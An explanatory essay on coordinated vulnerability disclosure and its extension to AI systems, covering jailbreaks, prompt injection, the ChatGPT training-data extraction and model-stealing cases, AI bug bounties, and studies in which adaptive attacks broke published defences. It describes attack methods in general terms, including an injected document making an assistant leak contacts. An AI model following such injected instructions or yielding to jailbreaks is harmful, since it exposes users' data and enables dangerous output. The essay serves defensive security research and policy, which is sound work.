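# Disclosing AI security vulnerabilities, and the case for attack research as defence

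## What disclosure is and where its rules came from

Vulnerability disclosure is telling other people about a security weakness in a computer system. Suppose a researcher testing a company's chatbot finds a way to make it show one customer another customer's records. The researcher can tell nobody, tell the company, or tell everyone. If the researcher tells nobody, the weakness remains for the next person to find. Telling the company privately helps only if the company acts on the report. Publishing the weakness warns customers, but it also informs thieves at the same time.

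Most of the rules that AI companies now apply to this choice come from ordinary software. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) reduces the process to two questions: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know? Everyone who learns of the weakness keeps asking them until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". CERT/CC accepts that a finder may reasonably do nothing from the start, for instance because the product is no longer supported.

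### The vocabulary

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security, such as a mistake in a login page that lets one customer read another's messages. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the vulnerability, such as a script that collects ten thousand people's messages overnight. A patch is a correction that the vendor (whoever makes or maintains the product) releases, such as a new version of the login page that checks who is requesting the messages.

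The disclosure window is the time between the private report and publication, during which the people involved keep the flaw secret. If the researcher writes to the vendor on 1 March and publishes on 30 May, the window is 90 days. The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation by users, so someone who ignores a phone update for three weeks has a patch gap of three weeks. Willis (2025), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, described an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap", in which the maker of a component has a fix ready but the companies that use the component in their own products haven't yet passed it on.

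Other terms are specific to AI. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as a cleverly worded request that gets a chatbot to write malware. Prompt injection is text that an attacker puts into material a model reads, and that the model then follows as an instruction. For example, when an AI assistant summarises a web page, a sentence in the page might make it forward the user's email to a stranger. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls this indirect prompt injection and also recognises a direct kind, which the user types in and which overlaps with jailbreaks. The programmer Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objects to classing jailbreaks as prompt injection at all. The difference matters for disclosure because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but is usually the victim of an injection hidden in a web page.

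*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader word "flaw" for any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice has a flaw in this sense, even if nobody has broken into it.

### From secrecy to a deadline

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a vulnerability told the vendor privately and took no further action. After CERT/CC was founded, it checked each report, alerted the vendor and published the details only when a fix was available. In *Full Disclosure*, the security writer Schneier (2001) argued that this gave vendors no reason to hurry, because a vulnerability stayed secret until they fixed it. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many vulnerabilities went unfixed for years.

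The reaction was full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw at once, without waiting for a fix. This happened mainly on Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin started in November 1993. Nobody moderated it for the first year and a half, so readers got a finder's full account, which CERT/CC might have reduced to a vague advisory. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, quote an early subscriber who praised a posting for giving the facts "without a bunch of legal noise". They also describe the campaign against Microsoft. In March 1997 a programmer, Jeremy Allison, released a tool that exposed weak password protection in Windows NT, and Microsoft answered that the problem was "not a security flaw". By 2002 Bill Gates was calling security the company's highest priority. Goerzen and Coleman give the hackers' pressure much of the credit. They rely heavily on interviews with people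 from that scene, who might be expected to favour that explanation, but Microsoft later hired several of its former critics.

Not all supporters of full disclosure wanted to use it against vendors. A 1999 article published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, describes its sole purpose as giving security-conscious people enough knowledge to judge their risks and act on them, and explicitly excludes publishing exploits and embarrassing vendors. In practice people did publish exploits, and opponents used this to argue against full disclosure. ZDNet reported that Marcus Ranum, founder of an intrusion-detection software company, told a security conference in July 2000 that full disclosure was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning people who break into computers with tools they could not have written themselves. A year later Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security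 response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and listed five pieces of malicious code, including Code Red and Nimda, that had followed researchers' demonstrations.

Schneier explained the dispute over disclosure using what he called the window of exposure, a graph of danger against time for a single vulnerability. Danger is low while nobody knows about the vulnerability, rises when someone finds it, rises again as word spreads, and jumps when somebody writes an exploit, because attackers then need no skill. It falls when the patch comes out, but never to zero, since many people do not install patches. The area under the curve represents the total harm. Advocates of secrecy hoped to shrink that area by keeping the curve low, and advocates of full disclosure by getting the patch released sooner. Who is right depends on how fast vendors move without pressure and how often attackers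 already know about the vulnerability, so the graph alone cannot settle the dispute.

CERT/CC moved toward a compromise in October 2000. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced on Bugtraq that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Active attacks or an especially serious threat could shorten the period, and a problem that required changing an established standard could lengthen it. CERT/CC would still not publish exploits, as Government Technology noted at the time. Supporters of full disclosure had been moving toward a compromise too. Schneier thought full disclosure had helped far more than it hurt, but he wanted researchers to give the vendor a few weeks' notice and then stick to the publication date, and he thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use exploits.

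The compromise was called "responsible disclosure", and the name caused a second dispute. Google's security team argued in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) that vendors were using the word to delay repairs indefinitely, sometimes for years, while making any researcher who lost patience look like the wrongdoer. The team proposed an upper limit of 60 days for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software. In the same month, Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced "responsible" with "coordinated". Katie Moussouris explained in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that the old word was too subjective. CERT/CC prefers "coordinated" for much the same reason: "responsible" can't settle a dispute in which the vendor thinks it irresponsible to publish without a patch and the finder thinks it irresponsible to take so long over the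 patch.

Microsoft and Google still disagreed about deadlines under the new name. Microsoft's version had no fixed deadline. The finder and vendor would try to agree on a timetable, and publishing details before the patch was justified only if attacks were already under way. Google wanted a deadline that applied even if the vendor objected. Coordinated disclosure now means first telling the party that can fix a flaw, then publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. This definition allows both approaches.

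Project Zero made the fixed deadline famous. It has given vendors 90 days since its launch, according to XDA Developers, but has changed its rule for bugs that are fixed early. Until 2019 it published after 90 days or once the vendor had fixed the bug, whichever came first. In 2020 it tried waiting the full 90 days in every case (Willis, 2020), hoping that vendors who wanted their users to have time to install a patch would ship it sooner. Vendors mostly didn't, and they still complained that technical details came out before most users had updated. Willis (2021) therefore announced "90+30", which gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and, if they met that deadline, gave users 30 days after the fix to install it before the details were published. A vendor that expected to be slightly late could ask for 14 days' grace, which was deducted from the 30. The table shows when Project Zero published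 the details under each rule, counting in days from the report.

| Vendor fixes the bug | Rule up to 2019 | Rule in 2020 | Rule from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On day 20 | About day 20 | Day 90 | Day 50 |
| On day 85 | About day 85 | Day 90 | Day 115 |
| On day 100, with grace | Some time after the patch | Day 100 | Day 120 |
| Not by day 90, no grace | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |

For bugs under active attack, the deadline was seven days instead of 90. Willis admitted that the extra month had a drawback, since defenders also use the technical details to test whether a patch works and to write rules that detect attacks. He expected to tighten the schedule to 84+28 days in 2022, but Project Zero kept 90+30 until November 2026, when it adopted a new policy.

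### What a deadline does

A deadline that holds whether or not a patch exists gives the vendor time and puts pressure on it. While the finder keeps quiet, the vendor's engineers can diagnose the problem, then write and test a patch. Testing matters because, as Moussouris pointed out, a patch that fails for one per cent of Microsoft's customers fails for millions of people. But the vendor no longer decides when the flaw becomes public, so if it delays, it risks having the flaw published before a patch is ready. Google added that the deadline also serves users, who at some point are better off knowing about a critical flaw, even an unrepaired one, because they can switch off the affected service.

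The deadline also restrains finders. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that it doesn't keep unpatched vulnerabilities secret because, in its experience, people who see no responsible route to publication often feel they have no choice but to publish on their own to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC says it doesn't demand a fix in 15 or 30 days because 45 is already hard for a large organisation, and a shorter limit would not realistically help.

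It is less clear how much the exact number of days matters. Google acknowledged in 2010 that there was no consensus on which disclosure policy was safer for users, and Project Zero's 2020 rule change did not significantly affect how fast vendors wrote patches. The general arrangement has nevertheless become official advice. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, tells suppliers to publish a disclosure policy that includes time frames. It also warns that a long period of secrecy does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the same flaw independently. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act legally requires suppliers operating there to have such a policy.

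### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

AI affects disclosure in two ways. The first is as a tool for finding vulnerabilities, as when a model reads a web browser's code and finds a mistake in how it handles memory. This is a conventional vulnerability that the vendor can patch, so the 90-day rule makes as much sense as it did when a person found the bug. But AI finds vulnerabilities faster and in greater numbers. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reports that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and attackers have the same kind of help.

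In the other case, the vulnerability is in the AI system itself. Some of its weaknesses are ordinary, since a chatbot runs on websites and servers like any other service. The old disclosure rules were written for servers, and they don't fit the model well. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, whose February 2025 version still uses the older name, treats the two separately. It covers misconfigured servers and common attacks on websites, but excludes adversarial testing of the company's models and directs jailbreak reports to a different address.

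A programmer can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code, but a model's weakness to a jailbreak comes from its training. Because a chatbot typically chooses its words partly at random, the same input can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the finder often has to report a success rate. That complicates the vendor's first job, which is to repeat the attack and confirm that it is real. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the finder accessed it and even the finder's location, whereas most reporting forms ask only for the model's name.

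Repair is also harder to define. NIST describes one family of jailbreaks that work because safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of a model's training. The model has learned enough to understand some inputs that are unlike anything its developer trained it to refuse. Training it to refuse one reported input blocks that input and perhaps close variants, but does not address the other inputs that safety training missed. In an earlier edition of its report, which Willison quotes, NIST conceded that there was "no comprehensive or foolproof solution" to such attacks. If a developer cuts an attack's success rate from 80 per cent to 5, it is unclear whether the flaw is fixed and whether the 30 days for installation begin. Vendors of ordinary software also argue about whether a bug is really fixed, and Silvanovich calls the question "somewhat unresolved" in that field, but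 with jailbreaks it comes up in almost every case.

It can also be hard to know whom to tell. CERT/CC ran into this problem when it published a note on adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a machine-learning system mislabels them. The weakness affected every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method. The inventors of gradient descent had not deployed the vulnerable products, and there was no list of the companies that had. A jailbreak can also affect several companies, since NIST notes that attackers can develop one on a model whose weights are public and then use it against other companies' closed models. A finder with such a transferable flaw must report it to each developer separately, as Anthropic asks, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers had trouble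 working out where to send a report, and they think this is partly why so many jailbreaks end up on social media.

Once a company has a fix for a hosted chatbot, it can apply it for everyone at once, because the model runs on the company's own computers. This nearly eliminates the patch gap that browsers have. Developers cannot do the same for models that people have downloaded, because they cannot reach those copies.

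People in the field hold four positions on disclosure and attack research, and some people hold more than one. Most favour coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. A second position, which many of them share, is that defence depends on attack research, because nobody can protect a system without knowing how it breaks. Attack research here means work whose main contribution is to find, demonstrate or improve a way of breaking a system. Others would publish at once, at least when the developer cannot fix the flaw and a delay would therefore achieve nothing. Some think researchers already publish more attacks than defenders can use, and should publish fewer.

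## The case for telling the developer first

A security flaw does the most damage while attackers know about it and users have no fix. The main argument for coordinated disclosure is that telling the developer first shortens that period. Suppose a developer needs 30 days to repair a flaw in its chatbot, and attackers need a week to turn a published description into a working exploit. If the finder publishes on day 0, attackers can use the flaw from day 7 to day 30. If the finder reports it privately and publishes only after the repair, attackers can't use it unless one of them discovers it independently. An attacker who did so on day 20 would have ten days to use it, but other attackers wouldn't have learned of it from the finder.

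The deadline is for developers who would otherwise do nothing. If it is 90 days, their customers hear about the flaw at most three months late. For this reason, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who both test the safeguards of AI models, want AI companies to adopt CERT/CC's system. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, they point out that under CERT/CC's rules no single vendor owns a vulnerability or can suppress it forever.

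How much the head start helps depends on whether the developer can use it. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024), who specialises in attacking machine-learning systems, calls a flaw patchable if the people who built the system can fix it and so stop anyone exploiting it. Carlini gives the example of a faulty website, whose owner can correct the fault on the server and protect every later visitor without anyone having to install anything. Carlini argues that the more patchable a flaw is, the more time the system's owner should get before publication.

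Supporters still want publication after the repair, because other developers may be making the same mistake. In an early project, Carlini and a co-author found that more than half of the Chrome browser extensions they studied were vulnerable to attack. They let the developers fix the faults, then published, because fixing those extensions would not stop people from writing new ones with the same weakness. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) notes that following the process also benefits reporters by demonstrating their good faith and helping them avoid a legal conflict with the company.

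### The process, step by step

Suppose a researcher finds that an AI assistant sometimes sends the user's contact list to a stranger after reading a certain kind of document. The researcher first has to reproduce the leak, since a single one might be a fluke. That means using test accounts, noting the model, version and settings, and running the same test many times. The count matters because some companies set a threshold. OpenAI (2026) pays for reports of this kind of prompt injection only if the behaviour is reproducible at least half the time. A leak that occurred in 60 runs out of 100 would meet that threshold, but one that occurred in 30 would fall short, even though an attacker who sent the document to thousands of people could still obtain many contact lists.

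Next the researcher works out who can fix the flaw. The assistant may be one company's app running on another company's model. The app maker can require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything, and the model's developer can train the model to ignore instructions hidden in documents. Either change would help, so the researcher should probably tell both companies. The report describes what happens, how often, and how to repeat it. The researcher sends it privately because an attacker could use the same instructions to cause the leak.

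The researcher and the companies then agree on a publication date. The researcher usually proposes 90 days and explains what will become public at the end, whether or not the companies have acted. During that time, the companies repeat the test, make their changes and ask the researcher to test again. The researcher then publishes an account of what went wrong, whom it affected and what changed, leaving out any detail that would still help an attacker.

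### Training data from ChatGPT

In one real case, the early stage took longer than this outline suggests. On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind, while working on an unrelated paper, noticed that ChatGPT responded very strangely to a certain kind of prompt. The team didn't understand why until 31 July, when they compared its output with The Pile, a public collection of text that researchers use to train models. Long passages matched word for word, which showed that ChatGPT was reproducing text from its training data.

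In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered more than ten thousand passages of ChatGPT's training data for $200 in query fees, and estimated that more money would yield over ten times as many. Some of the output contained personal information, including a real email address and phone number. Ordinary testing would have missed the problem, because ChatGPT seemed to repeat almost nothing from its training data in normal use. Under the attack, it repeated training data about 150 times as often.

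The team sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August, 50 days after the first strange response, and published it 90 days later, on 28 November. It had spent part of those first 50 days establishing what it had found, which required checking the output against about nine terabytes of text from the web. As far as the team could tell, the attack worked on no other company's production model, so only OpenAI needed to respond. The team also sent early drafts to the creators of the public models in the study.

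It is less clear what the 90 days achieved. The team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, explains that OpenAI could easily block the prompts by training the model to refuse them or by filtering them out. But this would patch the exploit without fixing the vulnerability, because the model has still memorised its training data and a different exploit might bring it out. The post doesn't report what OpenAI changed. Nasr and colleagues thought that by November it was safe to publish, and they wanted to warn companies against training models for privacy-sensitive uses without extreme safeguards. That warning would have been useful whether or not OpenAI had blocked the prompts. The delay was still worth having for the protection it gave against this one attack.

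### Part of a production model

The second case comes closer to the ideal. In 2020, some of the same researchers devised a way to steal part of a language model, but they saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial services. Companies such as OpenAI keep their models' internal numbers secret and let customers' software send requests through a programming interface, or API. The researchers found that some APIs returned enough information to reconstruct the model's final layer, which converts its internal state into a score for each possible next word.

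Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, asked OpenAI's permission before trying their attack on its models. They recovered the full final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For two versions of the newer gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the width, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent its state at each step, for $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering the full layer would have cost $2,000 or $8,000, depending on the version, and did not attempt it. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the team not to publish those of gpt-3.5-turbo. The team agreed and deleted the data.

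*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that the researchers had working in November 2023. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, as well as several popular services that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. According to the accompanying blog post of the same title, Google changed its API after the standard 90-day period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers published later that month.

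Both companies limited customers' ability to use two API features in the same request, which was the simplest defence. Removing either feature entirely would have harmed customers more, because each has legitimate uses. The theft was still possible but became considerably more expensive, as Carlini and colleagues estimated that the attack cost ten times as much without the combination. Anthropic needed no fix because its API had never offered one of the two features.

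This is good evidence that private notice can work. The companies knew about the flaw before the public did, and changed their products before anyone published instructions. The changes came about when the 90 days ran out. That fits the claim that deadlines make developers act, although a change to a widely used API might have taken three months anyway.

Not everyone agreed that the companies had a flaw to fix. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered much the same technique. They regarded it as a feature, because customers could use it to check which model a company was really serving and whether the company had changed it without telling them. They hoped that companies would leave it available. Coordinated disclosure cannot settle such a disagreement, because the finder tells the developer first and the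 developer will usually want to protect its own secrets. OpenAI had persuaded the other team to withhold the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, but it had no such agreement with Finlayson and colleagues, who published their estimate of about 4,096.

### How private notice became normal

When Carlini began attacking machine-learning models in 2018, the field had no disclosure rules. He and his colleagues considered notifying developers privately but decided it would do little good, because hardly anyone was using the models and a flaw in a research model put no customers at risk. Often the only people to tell were other academics who had published a paper. Carlini's group did write to these academics, mainly to check its own work for mistakes, and then published. Carlini doesn't think anyone has objected to this since.

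Once companies began selling the models to the public, there were users at risk, and the companies could protect them. Carlini describes a later project on data poisoning, which means slipping harmful examples into the data that a model learns from. The team showed that an attacker could do this to widely used image collections for less than $100. Before publishing, the team told the collections' maintainers, who added checks that detect altered images. It then published its findings because no single maintainer could stop poisoning in general.

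Developers have since set up channels for receiving reports, and some pay for them. In 2025 Google launched a separate bug bounty for AI, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws. It had previously handled AI reports under a general programme on the abuse of its products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* put the highest basic payment at $20,000, which bonuses could raise to $30,000. At one of Google's invitation-only events, held in Tokyo in April 2025, researchers filed more than 70 reports on its AI products and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

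OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for risks that do not count as conventional security vulnerabilities, such as an attacker hijacking a user's AI agent. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in occasional private campaigns. One of these, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all five of its biological safety questions with a single universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had offered the same sum for ten questions.

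Anthropic has gone further in one respect by asking outsiders to attack safeguards before it releases them. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in a filtering system that the public could not yet use. If a researcher finds a flaw then and the company repairs it, no user is exposed to it. In 2026 Anthropic also began accepting reports of jailbreaks that make its Fable 5 model help with cyberattacks.

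Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have backed the general approach. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they thought the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties could reduce risk, as vulnerability disclosure already does for ordinary software. But money and clear rules exist mostly for flaws that resemble ordinary software bugs. Jailbreaks, which are specific to AI, still have the narrowest reporting channels. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave counted only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with any concrete way to report one.

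### Flaws that several developers share

The attack on ChatGPT concerned one company, whereas the theft technique worked on at least two companies' services. Flaws are often transferable, meaning that similar systems share them. Longpre and colleagues cite Zou and colleagues, who in 2023 reported universal suffixes, pieces of text that could each jailbreak models from different companies when added to the end of a request.

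Transferable flaws make it much harder to choose a publication date. Suppose four companies share a flaw, and the fastest needs ten days to fix it while the slowest needs 80. Publishing on day 10 exposes the other three companies' users. If the finder waits until day 80, employees at all four companies know about the flaw for more than two months, and any of them could leak it. Companies that build products on those four models may not hear of the flaw at all. Nobody has a complete list of these companies, because they often build models into products without telling the public.

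*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, written in 2025 by Longpre and 33 co-authors who specialise in software security, machine learning, law and policy, proposed a way to relieve the finder of this coordination. It argued that many researchers who find a flaw never report it, or tell one developer and overlook others with the same problem.

The first proposal that Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* is a standard report form. It would identify the system, record the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy that the behaviour violates. For a flaw in what a model writes, the finder would also state how often the bad output appears. If every company accepted the same form, a researcher who found a transferable flaw could send one report to all of them. Staff comparing reports on different models could also recognise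 a shared flaw more easily.

Longpre and Appel also want developers to run broader disclosure programmes. Many companies offer only an email address, which gives the finder no way to follow a report's progress. The interface they propose would let a finder submit a report anonymously and keep talking to the company while it reproduces and repairs the flaw. They also want these programmes to cover failures of safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Under a programme limited to security, a researcher who found that a chatbot gave dangerous mental health advice might have nowhere to report it.

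The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass each report to everyone who could help, including the suppliers of training data, the model's developer, the sites that host copies of the model, app makers and, where relevant, government agencies. The public would hear after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the delay and consider requests for more time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a possible routing system in which each report carries tags and organisations subscribe to the ones that concern them. Meta, for example, would automatically receive any report tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models.

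Parts of this now exist. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool from Longpre and colleagues, produces a standard report that the finder can send to several recipients at once. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* explains that an organisation receiving such a report can deal with the flaw on its own or coordinate repairs among the affected vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a central body that would also grade every jailbreak on one public scale, notify all the affected companies and governments at the same time, and publish how long each company took to fix its models.

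A centre would give finders one place to report, and it could set one disclosure date for everybody. It would also hold many working attacks on flaws that companies had not yet fixed, which would make it a target for spies and criminals. CERT/CC already runs this risk with ordinary software. The risk is probably greater with transferable flaws, because a single leaked report could affect several of the largest AI services at once.

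### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on someone being able to fix the flaw. In the theft case, two companies could change an API, but companies disagree about whether jailbreaks can be fixed in response to a report. Google has said that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block an entire class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. That would make a private report useful even when it describes only one jailbreak, though the case for keeping quiet for 90 days is weaker if Google is right.

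The deadline also depends on publication doing some good if no fix arrives. It usually does, because users can stop using the product and the company faces embarrassment. Carlini describes an exception. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found that he could change other students' enrolment and even withdraw them from the university. The people who built the system had left long before, and nobody remaining could fix it. Students had to use it, and no other university was likely to copy it, so he kept the flaw secret for four years. Publishing it under a strict 90-day rule would have exposed the students to pranksters without helping them.

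Telling the developer first also assumes that nobody else knows about the flaw, which was only partly true in both of the main cases. In early August 2023, weeks before OpenAI received its report, several people independently noticed the behaviour behind the ChatGPT attack, and at least one described it on Twitter. None of them realised that the model was repeating its training data. The team thought it remarkable that nobody had realised this sooner, given that ChatGPT had about a hundred million weekly users. In the theft case, by Carlini's account, the second discovery became public only a week after the first. If it had come out three months earlier, the public would have learned of it before either company changed its API.

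These near misses are better evidence for a short window than for immediate publication. In both cases the secret lasted long enough to be useful, but it might not have lasted a year. Neither case shows how long a secret would last now that AI systems can search for flaws too.

Finally, the argument depends on goodwill from both sides. The finder has to resist selling the flaw or publishing early for attention, and the developer has to read the report and act on it. The theft case was unusually favourable because most of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI, so the team had colleagues inside the two companies that changed their products. An outsider may get a different reception. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical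 weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers, and they do listen to it, but they still dispute how serious its findings are and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

A publication deadline is supposed to protect the public when a developer won't act voluntarily, but some bounties have no deadline. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires every participant to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that this covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has already fixed, unless the company consents to publication. OpenAI's bounty for biological and chemical risks has similar terms. The finder still tells the developer first, but no date is set for telling the public. That is much closer to the unlimited secrecy of the early 1990s than to coordinated disclosure. It is also unclear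 whether someone who has signed may warn another company with the same flaw.

Companies reasonably fear that people will publish a working jailbreak for weapons questions, but they can prevent that with a narrower agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest one that keeps the full prompts and harmful answers secret. It would let researchers tell governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Anthropic already allows something similar for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anyone can send a report without signing an agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies.

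## The case that defence depends on attack research

Coordinated disclosure tells people what to do once they have found a flaw. It doesn't explain why anyone should go looking for flaws, and looking carries a risk, because a researcher who works out how to break a system has made something that a criminal could use. Attack researchers usually defend their work with some version of this argument:

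1. A defence is secure only if it withstands attacks that someone has designed to break it.
2. The people who build a defence rarely find those attacks themselves.
3. Someone independent therefore has to attack the defence before anyone relies on it.

Suppose a company builds a filter to protect its email assistant from prompt injection. It tests the filter on 500 known injections and finds that only five get past, a failure rate of one per cent. But an attacker who wants to read a customer's email can ignore the 495 injections that the filter blocks and use one of the other five, or write new ones until something works. Customers need to know how the filter will handle new attacks, which this test did not measure.

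A benchmark is a standard test that lets people compare systems by their scores. Carlini thinks there can be no single benchmark for security because attackers adapt, so the only attack that matters is the one designed for the defence in question. Benchmarks work well for a program that recognises cats, because cats do not change their appearance when the program improves. Carlini admits that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys puzzles, but he also thinks the work is important, since "you can't fix something if you don't know it's broken".

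The second premise is less obvious, because the builder of a defence is often in the best position to find its weaknesses. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and advise anyone who proposes a defence to spend time trying to break it by hand. So the premise has to be about what builders do in practice, and the evidence for it is how their defences have fared when other people attacked them.

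### The record of broken defences

The early evidence comes from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers had proposed many defences against adversarial examples, in this case slightly altered pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied ten detection methods from seven papers written over the previous year and broke all of them. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them.

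The following year Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted, and broke seven of them. Those seven had looked strong because they interfered with the standard way of searching for adversarial examples. The adversarial examples still existed, and other search methods found them.

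By 2020, people who proposed defences had begun to test them with adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen such defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them. This is the best evidence for the second premise, because the builders knew they needed adaptive attacks and tried them, yet still missed attacks that outsiders found.

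According to Nasr and colleagues, defences for language models were tested less well than earlier defences. Many developers of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection had gone back to testing against fixed lists of old attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve of these defences, adapting its methods to each. Its attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

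| Year | Defences tested | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 detectors of adversarial examples | 10 |
| 2018 | 9 image-classifier defences accepted at ICLR | 7 |
| 2020 | 13 defences whose builders had tried adaptive attacks | 13 |
| 2025 | 12 language-model defences | 12, most of them more than 90% of the time |

The gap was large for individual defences too. The developers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had reported that attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time, but Nasr and colleagues measured 96 per cent. Two other defences, which arrange the model's instructions more carefully, let through as few as 1 per cent of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95 per cent of adaptive ones. The most resistant of four filters failed 71 per cent of the time. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. In a selected set of scenarios,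 automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in every case.

Nasr and colleagues gave themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. The figures therefore don't mean that 96 of every 100 ordinary attacks on such a system would work, and they accept that filters are still useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. They also chose most of the targets themselves, so the table doesn't show what share of all defences would fail. The 2018 result is less open to this objection because a conference had made much of the selection.

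Carlini is also an author of all four studies. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said it was probably true that his papers had broken more image-classifier defences than everyone else's combined. He also described breaking a defence published at a top security conference in an hour or two. Less experienced attackers might have broken fewer of the defences in the table, but a system's users need protection from the best attacker who is interested in them, and one attacker can write an exploit that many others can use.

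### Why testing is getting harder

Better testing is the obvious remedy for this record, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that it has become harder to tell whether an attack or a defence works. In the older research on images, the attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, or about 3 per cent. The attack succeeded if the classifier then mislabelled the picture, which anyone could check.

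A jailbreak succeeds if the model produces something harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask a second language model to judge the answers. If a chatbot responds to a request for bomb-making instructions with confident nonsense, a crude judge may count this as a successful attack because the chatbot didn't refuse. Even a person without expert knowledge may be unable to tell that the instructions are useless. A judge can also make a defence look better than it is if the developer uses the same judge as a filter, because the filter removes every answer that the judge would mark as harmful. The defence then gets a perfect score even if it lets through harmful answers that the judge doesn't recognise.

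A tester also has to check that the defended model can still do its job, since a chatbot that refuses every request is safe but useless. For an image classifier, testers did this by measuring its accuracy on ordinary pictures. A chatbot has no comparable single task, because people use it for everything from homework to tax returns.

The range of possible attacks has grown as well. An attacker can send a language model any text, and someone who has downloaded the model can also alter it. Automated search works poorly across so many possibilities, and Rando and colleagues found that people were still better at discovering the worst cases, which makes thorough testing expensive. Tests may also be impossible to repeat, because companies change their hosted models without announcing it. If a jailbreak works in March and fails in April, outsiders can't tell whether the developer fixed the underlying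 weakness or only blocked one input. Quick fixes after a private report are good for users, but they make it harder for researchers to measure progress.

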